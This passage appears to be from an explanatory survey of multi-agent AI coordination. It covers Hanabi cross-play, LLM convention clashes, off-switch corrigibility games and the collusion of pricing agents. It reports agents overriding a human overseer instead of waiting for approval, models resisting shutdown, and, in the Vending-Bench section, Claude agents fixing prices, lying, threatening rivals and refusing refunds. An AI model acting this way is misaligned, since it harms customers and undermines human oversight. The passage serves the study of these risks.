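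Training agents to avoid private codes can lower their scores with familiar partners. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reported that other-play agents scored 23.98 points in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play, with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained by the paper's own method to use no conventions scored 20.52 in self-play, about 3.5 points lower, and 20.41 in cross-play, about 3 points higher.

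By 2025, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores had almost disappeared in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard learning algorithm but gave agents a larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices random during training. After training, the agents always took the action to which their policy gave the highest probability. With two players, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, compared with 24.51 and 15.45 with a smaller bonus. With four players, the larger bonus raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10.

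Forkel and colleagues also proved that a large enough bonus leads an idealised version of the training to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. But the policy may be poor. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

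The agents in most of these experiments differ only in the random numbers used in training, whereas real companies would also write different code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) varied details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule, and obtained 11 competent versions of other-play for Yokai. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version.

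This is encouraging, but every version still used other-play. In the general problem, which researchers call *zero-shot coordination*, developers may agree on a training method beforehand, but not on what their agents will do in a particular game. They still need some agreement, though much less than a full set of conventions. Hu and colleagues prove that when a game has no meaningful labels, an agreement to use other-play would hold without enforcement, because if one developer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too.

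### Conventions that language models bring with them

A language model can play a game without first practising with a copy of itself, so it is less likely to have a private code. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with copies of the weaker o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3, so mixing partners did not cause the collapse seen in specially trained agents. The scores are somewhat generous because a team that used up its lives kept its points, while earlier studies of coordination usually gave it zero.

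Language models can still learn clashing conventions from their training data. Hammond and colleagues created such a clash deliberately in their driving experiment, where cars tuned to American and Indian rules usually blocked an emergency vehicle. They had GPT-4 generate examples of each country's rules, reviewed the examples, and used them to fine-tune two copies of GPT-3.5. A vision model then described a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind, and each driver model chose a manoeuvre, such as moving to the right lane.

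Hammond and colleagues caution that the set-up was simple and may not reflect real vehicles, which have complex sensors and continuous control. The comparison is also imperfect because the models that rarely failed had no fine-tuning. Testing two models tuned to the *same* country's rules would have shown more directly how much of the failure came from conflicting rules.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that more recent models can disagree without any such tuning. One of their games has two players, Alice and Bob, who share every gain and loss. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can turn on a lamp that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain half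 a point.

The lamp has two possible codes, "on means cat" and "on means dog". Players score 10 points if they use the same code and lose 10 if they use opposite codes. Strangers should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points. Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partners had been developed independently. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently better but chose "on means cat" anyway. GPT-5.2 decided that "on means dog" was the natural reading, and the pair lost 10 points.

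Even copies of the same model sometimes failed to coordinate. Grok 4.1 Fast lost points in 53 per cent of games with itself, and GPT-5.2 in 9 per cent. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. Instead, it usually turned the lamp on whichever animal it saw, so the lamp gave Bob no information.

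Hayler and colleagues then gave both players a short instruction to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. Both models removed the wall every time and scored 5. The same instruction worsened results in a ten-round version of a similar game, where players have time to establish a code. Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 96 points to 50 because the players took the safe option in every round.

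This text is a rule that each agent can follow, and be checked against, on its own. Following it secures the 5 points that strangers can guarantee. The other 5 points require both players to use the same lamp code, and a general warning against arbitrary conventions cannot specify that code.

### When the agents can talk

Communication should help much more once the agents share an objective. Hammond and colleagues explain that one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can adapt, because nobody gains by lying. When each car served only its own passenger, a promise to take B was worthless. With a common objective, the car that hears the promise takes A, and the pair scores 4. Even identical cars can do this. Each tosses a coin to choose which road to announce, and both toss again if they name the same one, which takes two rounds on average.

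Agents can also fail to coordinate when each has information the others lack. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate X, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate Y. If the points count equally, each agent has good reason to favour X before the discussion, but Y is the better choice because together they know four points for Y and only three for X. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*.

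Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a test, with decisions about hiring, investment and property. Groups of four copies of a Claude model discussed the facts and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. In groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model in the comparison, a majority chose the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 per cent of the time.

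Four independent coin tosses would give the better option a majority 31 per cent of the time, so most of the value of the agents' knowledge was lost in the discussion. The high solo scores show that the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Anthropic compares this with studies of human groups, in which members either never mention the facts that only they know or drop them once a consensus has formed.

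A rule such as "state every fact you have before you vote" might help, and one could give it to each agent separately. Unlike "take the odd calls", it is useful whatever instructions the other agents have. But the listeners also have to give enough weight to a fact that only one agent reports. Anthropic warns that just making agents more trusting would make them easier to deceive. In a separate experiment, where one of four sources lied to the agent, frequent lies lowered the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models to 62 per cent.

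Agents had a different kind of trouble dividing up work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game together in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and code repository. Agents proposed each change as a *pull request*, which became part of the game only once someone merged it. The researchers measured what proportion of pull requests agents merged and how much they worked on files that others had also written.

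With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never merged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its pull requests while also doing substantial work on shared files. Specifying a type of team in the prompt, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

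Keeping to separate files can be a sensible way to divide work, so it is not necessarily a failure. Anthropic measured how the agents worked rather than how good their games were, and every model's games were poor, including Sonnet 5's. The experiment therefore shows that the models had trouble working on the same material, but not that more file sharing would have produced a better game.

Some of the trouble arose because the agents were so similar. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. Like the identical cars, copies tend to make the same choice even when they need to make different ones. Similarity matters less when agents do not depend on one another's work. In one search of software, 45 cooperating copies of Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities. In the parts of the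 code that separate agents also searched, the group found about as many as they did for the same amount of computation.

### Is this only a lack of capability?

Someone could argue that nothing is wrong with the objective in any of these cases, and that better agents would coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect this, and the hidden-profile results and a training experiment by Ramesh and colleagues support them. In that experiment, a small model trained on rated Hanabi moves more than doubled its score, and its win rate in a different cooperative game rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

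But greater capability does not reliably help. In the lamp game, the small model Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Anthropic likewise concludes that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or from individual alignment, although its own hidden-profile scores rose with capability.

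Some loss would also remain however capable the agents were. Two perfect reasoners in identical cars, with no message, signal or difference between them, cannot average more than 3.2 points. Perfect reasoners who meet as strangers in the lamp game can recognise that they have no common code and take the guaranteed 5 points, but they cannot deduce which code the other would have used. The remaining loss, 0.8 points in the car game and 5 in the lamp game, is what the agents would gain from an agreement, which neither can make alone.

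More capable agents or better separate instructions may be enough to solve the hidden profile. But the routes, the lamp and the ambulance need a relational specification, because "pull over to the right" is a good rule only if the other drivers have it too. A common objective makes such a specification much easier to maintain. Once the developers agree on a side of the road, none of them gains by instructing a car to use the other side, so they need a way to choose the convention and publicize it, but no toll or penalty to enforce it.

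## Two systems that would each wait for human approval if alone

An agent that could do harm should be willing to wait for a person's approval. Whether it waits can depend on what other agents do, just as the best road for one driver depends on which road another driver takes.

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, they wanted such an agent to tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. The models below mostly concern an agent's willingness to be turned off.

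### Why an uncertain agent waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims only to benefit a person but does not know exactly what that person values. The agent is considering an action worth *U* to the person. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for a decision, or switch itself off. The table shows what the person gets for each option.

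| | Person switches the agent off | Person lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits** | 0 | *U* |
| **Agent acts** | *U* | *U* |
| **Agent switches itself off** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an assistant could book a non-refundable flight that is equally likely to be worth 4 points or −2 points to its principal. Booking it at once is worth 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, a principal who judges correctly approves the good booking and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 2 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the principal never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

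The assistant benefits from waiting because the person's decision carries information about *U*. If a coin toss decided whether the booking went ahead, waiting would be worth only half a point, and booking at once would be better.

Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. In the model, the person approves an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures the person's irrationality. When β is close to 0, the person almost never errs. When β is 1, the person approves an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time. When β is very large, the person approves good and bad actions alike about half the time.

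Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) showed in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that if an agent's belief about *U* is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When μ is positive, the agent's choice is between waiting and acting, which differ only if the person refuses. A refusal avoids a loss if the action was worth −*x* and forgoes a gain if it was worth +*x*. The person is e^(*x*/β) times as likely to refuse the bad action as the good one. Under the normal distribution, however, the agent is e^(2μ*x*/σ²) times as likely to be proposing the good action as the bad one. The two effects cancel for every *x* when 2μ/σ² = 1/β, or μ = σ²/(2β). If μ is higher, the agent loses more from mistaken refusals than it gains from correct ones.

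If σ² and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits, one that expects 0.6 acts, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off. If β rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the agent that expects 0.4 acts too. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

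A designer cannot just make the agent as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of further information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later work by Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

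Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent in their game could represent all AI systems together, which assumes that the systems make decisions as a single agent.

### Two nations in a cyber crisis

In the version by Agrawal and colleagues, several agents each have their own action and choose simultaneously whether to take it, wait or switch off. An agent is *individually corrigible* if, when all the others are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. A group is *corrigible* if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. The definitions cover only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random.

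An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the definitions with two nations that use AI systems to respond to cyber threats. Both systems detect a dangerous vulnerability in the global undersea cable network. The available responses are powerful but risky, and if one nation delays, the other may impose a solution that suits itself. System 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

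| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Payoffs are highest when both systems wait and the nations coordinate through diplomacy. A system that acts while the other waits secures its own nation's infrastructure first. If both act, their responses interfere with each other.

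When the other system is off, each system gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so each is individually corrigible. When both are on, both waiting is an equilibrium, because each gets 6 and would get only 4 by acting instead. But if both act, each gets 3 and would get only 2 by waiting instead. This is also an equilibrium, so the pair counts as incorrigible.

The equilibrium the systems reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Switching off is never the best choice, which leaves acting and waiting. Suppose system 1 expects system 2 to act with probability *q* and otherwise to wait. For system 1, waiting is then worth 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 4*q*, and acting is worth 3*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − *q*. Acting is therefore better only if *q* is greater than two thirds.

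A system with no idea what the other will do should therefore wait, since at even odds waiting is worth 4 and acting 3.5. The payoffs alone do not make the bad outcome likely, and calling the pair incorrigible means only that such an outcome could sustain itself. The label is still a useful warning, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that developers make conservative assumptions about adversaries. A developer who judges each option by its worst result will choose to act, since acting always brings at least 3 and waiting can bring 2, so two cautious developers could produce the result both want to avoid.

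The test of individual corrigibility is also rather weak, because it covers only the case where the other system is off. System 1 would also pass if the other system were on and waiting, and fails only if the other acts. Its developer could discover this by testing it against a simulated opponent that acts, without seeing the real one. A stricter standard for individual agents would carry over to the group. If every agent does at least as well by waiting *whatever the others do*, then everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and no agent has a reason not to wait in any equilibrium.

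Each nation could meet that standard by instructing its system always to wait. But if the other system acts, a nation whose system waits gets 2 instead of 3, so it should give this instruction only if it thinks the probability that the other system will wait is at least one third. Each nation lacks assurance about the other's instructions and can get it only through some arrangement between the two. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the arrangement needs no penalty for breaking it, because a nation that expects the other's system to wait does best if its own system waits too.

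Seeing the other system's move could provide the assurance. If system 1 had to move first and system 2 could see the move, system 1 would wait, because system 2's best reply to waiting would be to wait too. In a real crisis, however, a system that is waiting now can still act a minute later, so the other system would need a reason to believe it will keep waiting.

A developer could also make deference a fixed priority that doesn't depend on the payoffs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this kind of approach, using a small set of separate utilities in which obedience ranks above task success. If the ranking works as intended, no advantage from acting first can outweigh deference. But a nation that adopts such a system alone is still harmed if its rival acts.

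### When corrigibility composes

The cyber crisis is an illustration and does not fit the general model of Agrawal and colleagues. In that model, one person oversees all the agents. Everyone receives the same payoff from each outcome, but the agents may have different beliefs about what that payoff is, and each knows what the others believe. The person knows the true payoffs but makes mistakes, as in the single-agent game. Let *u*₁ be the payoff if only agent 1's action takes place, and *u*₂ the payoff if only agent 2's does. The payoff when both take place depends on how the actions combine.

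If the combined value of the two actions is *u*₁ + *u*₂, agents that are each corrigible alone remain corrigible together. The second agent's action adds the same amount whether the first agent acts, waits or switches off, so it cannot change which option is best for the first. The person can also decide on each action separately, because the value of approving one does not depend on the other. This result holds for any beliefs with well-defined averages and for any number of agents.

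When the value of both actions together is not the sum of their separate values, the agents' beliefs matter. If agent 2 is going to act, agent 1's marginal contribution is the value of both actions together minus *u*₂. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agent 1 will wait if and only if its belief about this contribution passes the single-agent test for waiting. For example, if σ² and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were alone. But if the other agent is going to act and taking both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution is 0.55, so it acts.

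In their main example, two agents each handle an advertising campaign for the same marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, again with σ² and β equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each agent would wait for approval if the other were off.

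With both agents present, the only pure equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. Agent 1 does better to launch whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, because the manager might reject campaign 1 and spend the whole budget on campaign 2. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but when agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better to launch too. If both waited, agent 1 would expect 0.39 instead of −0.10, and agent 2 would expect 0.40 instead of 0.10. This example is therefore stronger than the cyber crisis, which also has a good equilibrium.

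This equilibrium depends on two conditions. One is that the agents disagree. If the other launches, agent 1 launches only if it expects its own campaign to be better than the other's by more than 0.4, and agent 2 only if it expects its own to be better by more than 0.6. Two agents with the same beliefs cannot both expect this, so sharing their evidence until they agreed would rule out this equilibrium, though not necessarily every other failure.

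The other condition is that the manager makes many mistakes. A perfectly reliable manager always chooses the best option available, and an agent that waits only gives the manager more options. Waiting therefore never makes the result worse, whatever the campaigns are worth, so it never makes the average result worse under any beliefs. In this model, agents under a perfectly reliable person always form a corrigible group. In the advertising example, the manager doesn't need to be perfect. If β is below about 0.42, meaning the manager approves a campaign worth −1 no more than about 8 per cent of the time, agent 1 prefers to wait even when agent 2 launches, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

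Agrawal and colleagues also mapped the equilibria for other beliefs, using the same division of the budget. When each agent expected the two campaigns to be equally good, groups failed either because an agent switched itself off rather than wait or because no pure equilibrium existed. None failed by overriding the manager. Switching off counts as a failure under their definition, but is far less worrying than acting without permission. When each agent judged its own campaign differently from the other's, both agents acted in some cases, and in some of these, both waiting was also an equilibrium.

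They conclude that the result for additive values is "knife-edge rather than robust". The general guarantee does fail as soon as values stop adding up exactly, but some pairs of agents still wait. With the bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.2 from its own action has an expected contribution of 0.35 and still waits. Small departures from additivity change the decision only for agents near the threshold, not for those that clearly prefer waiting.

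A more reliable human may not help when the agents' interests conflict. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied two agents that can each take one of two actions or ask a human which to take. They call a game corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both agents to ask. The cyber crisis would also fail this standard. When neither agent's best action depended on the other, both became more willing to ask as the human became more rational. But when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases an agent asked less often as the human became more rational.

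The same paper examines an agent that defends a network against an attacker, and only the defender can ask a human. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs makes asking worthwhile, but if the human chooses at random, the defender never does better by asking. Dable-Heath and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the human, so it cannot exploit the delay that asking causes.

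All these models leave out much of what real agents do. Agrawal and colleagues note that their agents cannot communicate, move in turn or revise their beliefs, and that their model has only one principal. Removing any of these limits could make waiting easier or harder. Neither paper tested a trained system, so the numbers show what agents with certain payoffs and beliefs should do, not how often real agents override their overseers.

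### Harmless apart, harmful together

Two formal results from 2026 address safety more generally. They concern what agents can do, or will do, once they are together, and involve neither payoffs nor equilibria.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set of capabilities and rules. Under each rule, certain capabilities together produce another. The system is safe if applying the rules can never produce a forbidden capability. For example, suppose one agent can read a clinic's list of names and patient numbers, and another can read a list of patient numbers and diagnoses. The agents can tell who has which illness only if they combine the lists.

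This example has the same structure as Spera's proof. The proof has three capabilities and a single rule, which is that the first two together produce the third, forbidden one. An agent with only one of the first two is safe, but a group whose members have both between them can reach the forbidden capability. The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions, because if every capability followed from a single other one, some member could already reach anything the group could.

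The theorem assumes that the agents pool all their capabilities and never lose them. If the clinic prevents its agents from exchanging data, the harmful combination never arises. It also assumes a complete list of rules and forbidden results. With such a list, anyone can check the group by combining its members' capabilities and applying the rules, which takes little computing time. Writing the list is difficult in practice, especially when the agents belong to different organisations.

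Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can combine into dangerous ones. There is little evidence on how often this matters for AI agents. Spera reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contained a step that required several capabilities at once. Such steps are ordinary dependencies, such as a flight booking that requires both a price and a visa check, so the figure does not measure how often harm occurs. The origin of the figure is also unclear, because Spera attributes the data to public benchmarks, while *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) attributes the same percentage to a telecommunications deployment.

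Franco and Gershenson define an agent as unsafe if it ever asks to run a program from a dangerous class. In the proof of their theorem, a sender only sends one fixed number, and a receiver runs a dangerous program only if it receives one particular number. Each is safe alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver gets no message. Together they are unsafe exactly when the two numbers match.

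It follows that no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. As with the two agents on one telephone line, the safe pairs do not form a product set. A list that allows sender 1 with receiver 2 and sender 2 with receiver 1 also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe.

Under the theorem, an inspector could still keep a cautious list, approving only agents that never run a dangerous program whatever messages they receive. Any group of these agents is safe by this definition, but the list excludes receivers that would be harmless in most groups. It is hard to establish that an agent belongs on the list, because a test can try only some of the possible messages.

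Franco and Gershenson prove that if the agents are deterministic and have limits on memory, message size and the running time of their tools, a procedure can in principle always decide whether a given starting point leads to danger. The procedure follows the whole system until the system does something dangerous, stops or repeats an earlier state. But the number of states multiplies with every agent. Ten agents with 1,000 possible states each have 10³⁰ joint states, too many to check one by one. Franco and Gershenson also show that the information needed to recognise a danger may be spread across several agents, so someone who monitors only one of them cannot see the danger.

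Models that are each consistent on their own can still contradict one another. One model might give a team a 60 per cent chance of winning a match, while another gives it a 60 per cent chance of not winning. Each estimate is reasonable alone, but together they add up to 120 per cent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) tested four language models on 1,876 sets of linked claims and found such contradictions in between 33 and 94 per cent of the sets. Giving the models more information, telling them how the claims were divided, or asking another model to combine the answers either failed to help or made matters worse. A mathematical correction to the combined probabilities removed the contradictions. Kotawala also finds that consistent parts are enough when, again, the joint requirement has a product structure.

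One counterexample is enough to prove that safety does not compose, so these theorems do not establish how often real groups fail. Only experiments with teams of agents can show that. The theorems also define "alone" narrowly. Spera's agents have nobody to share capabilities with, and Franco and Gershenson's receiver gets no messages, just as the test for individual corrigibility assumes that every other agent is off. A certificate issued under those conditions is valid only while they hold.

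One response is to write the conditions into the certificate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the safety layers of a single agent. Each layer guarantees something with a stated probability, provided that the layer before it has kept its own guarantee. If each of three layers succeeds 99 per cent of the time under that condition, all three succeed together about 97 per cent of the time. The layers do not have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier layers into account. The paper leaves the extension to several agents as future work. With several agents, each developer's guarantee would have to rest on assumptions about agents that other developers build and can change.

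## Sellers that each maximise profit and raise prices together

Most of the failures described so far are failures to cooperate. When competing sellers use AI agents to set prices, the agents may instead cooperate to raise prices, at customers' expense. They can do this without any seller asking for it, because raising prices together can increase the long-run profit that each agent maximises for its seller.

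Suppose two shops sell similar umbrellas, which cost them 2 each. Shop A's daily sales are 14, minus twice its own price, plus B's price, and B's sales follow the same rule. If each shop chooses the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both charge 6. This is the *competitive price*, the Nash equilibrium of a single day's trading. Someone who owned both shops would charge 8, which brings the highest total profit. The table shows daily profits at these two prices, with A's first.

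| | B charges 6 | B charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 6** | 32, 32 | 40, 24 |
| **A charges 8** | 24, 40 | 36, 36 |

On a single day, charging 6 is better whatever the other shop does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the shops set prices every day, and each charges 8 but will switch to 6 for good if the other undercuts it. A shop that undercuts gains 4 today and loses 4 on every later day, so undercutting is not profitable if the shop values each day's profit at least half as much as the previous day's. A three-day price war is enough to deter undercutting if the shop values each day's profit at least 55 per cent as much as the previous day's.

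Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the sellers do it without talking. A similar threat helped the two cars take turns on the faster road, but here it harms the customers. At a price of 8, the shops together earn 8 more per day, while their customers lose 28. Of that loss, 24 is the extra cost of the 12 umbrellas they still buy, and 4 is the benefit they would have had from buying 4 more at the lower price.

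### Learning algorithms that discover retaliation

The best-known simulations used Q-learning, which long predates language models. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every period, it moves the estimate for the price it just charged partway towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the next situation. It chooses prices at random at first and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates.

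Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such algorithms compete, each with 15 possible prices. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 3,375 entries (225 situations times 15 prices). The algorithms could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. After learning, they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist could make over the competitive level.

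Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms kept prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation or because they had not learned that undercutting raises profit. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the algorithms gave less weight to the future. When each period counted 35 per cent as much as the one before, they earned only 16 per cent of the possible extra profit, and about 12 of those 16 percentage points could have come from the coarse list of prices. When the algorithms had memory and gave enough weight to the future, they answered a price cut with a temporary price war and then slowly returned to the old prices.

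Learning was very slow, taking about 850,000 periods with middling settings, or eight years if a period lasts five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that a firm has no use for profits on such a timescale. The result also requires competitors to adopt the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, even though a simple alternative would earn more. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would first need an explicit cartel agreement.

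Firms could shorten the wait by training their algorithms in a simulation. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the share of extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20. Like the Hanabi agents, the algorithms had learned conventions that worked only with a particular partner. They still recovered most of the profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

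Many other algorithms compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven algorithms in a market for identical goods, where every customer goes to the cheaper seller and competition pushes the price almost down to cost. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB were near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed, although UCB learns only from its own profits and ignores the rival's price. High prices can therefore arise even when neither seller can retaliate against the other.

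### Language models as sellers

A language model can set sensible prices from the start, so the objection about slow learning does not apply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, for 300 periods per run. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise the user's long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a computer.

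The product cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. In the "profit" version, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the "undercutting" version, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, averaging 1.69 with the undercutting version and more with the profit version, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and prices averaged 1.79.

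The agents' plans suggest that they may keep prices high to avoid a price war. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those treated it as something to avoid. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose the next price. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The plans therefore influence pricing, but these effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

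The retaliation was also mild. With the profit version, a price cut of 10 cents by one agent predicted a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. If that pattern continued, a lasting cut by one agent would eventually lead the other to cut its price by about a fifth as much. An agent charging 1.80 could still gain by permanently cutting its price to 1.60. Unless larger cuts provoke a stronger response, the agents were partly missing an opportunity to profit from lower prices, and their high prices fit the textbook account less well than those of the Q-learning algorithms.

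Real competitors differ from one another more than two copies of GPT-4 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers using small open models from DeepSeek. A "patient" agent is one prompted to value future profits.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and one that maximises immediate profit | 10% |
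| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one based on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these differences weakened collusion, as did adding a fourth or fifth seller. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Even with such differences, prices can stay well above the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the more capable GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 per cent above that level. The markup was 36 per cent with unequal patience and 42 per cent with unequal data.

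Prices also depend on how a company connects the model to the market. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the full price history and set one price every period kept prices high even for identical goods. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, produced a list of probabilities from which the software drew the prices. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost.

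Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them. Language-model agents did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to sell.

### Sellers that can talk

In 2026, Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In round 1, one agent had argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche.

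Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but the matching alone is weak evidence because competing sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price. How far that price is above the competitive one matters more than the match.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending-machine businesses and can write to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to its rivals. The model later noted, "my pricing coordination worked".

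Claude models in the simulation formed illegal cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic had by August 2026 attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8. Changing how individual agents were trained was therefore enough to stop open price-fixing in the simulation, but we cannot infer from this whether Opus 4.8 would also refrain from silently matching a high price.

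### Petrol stations in Germany

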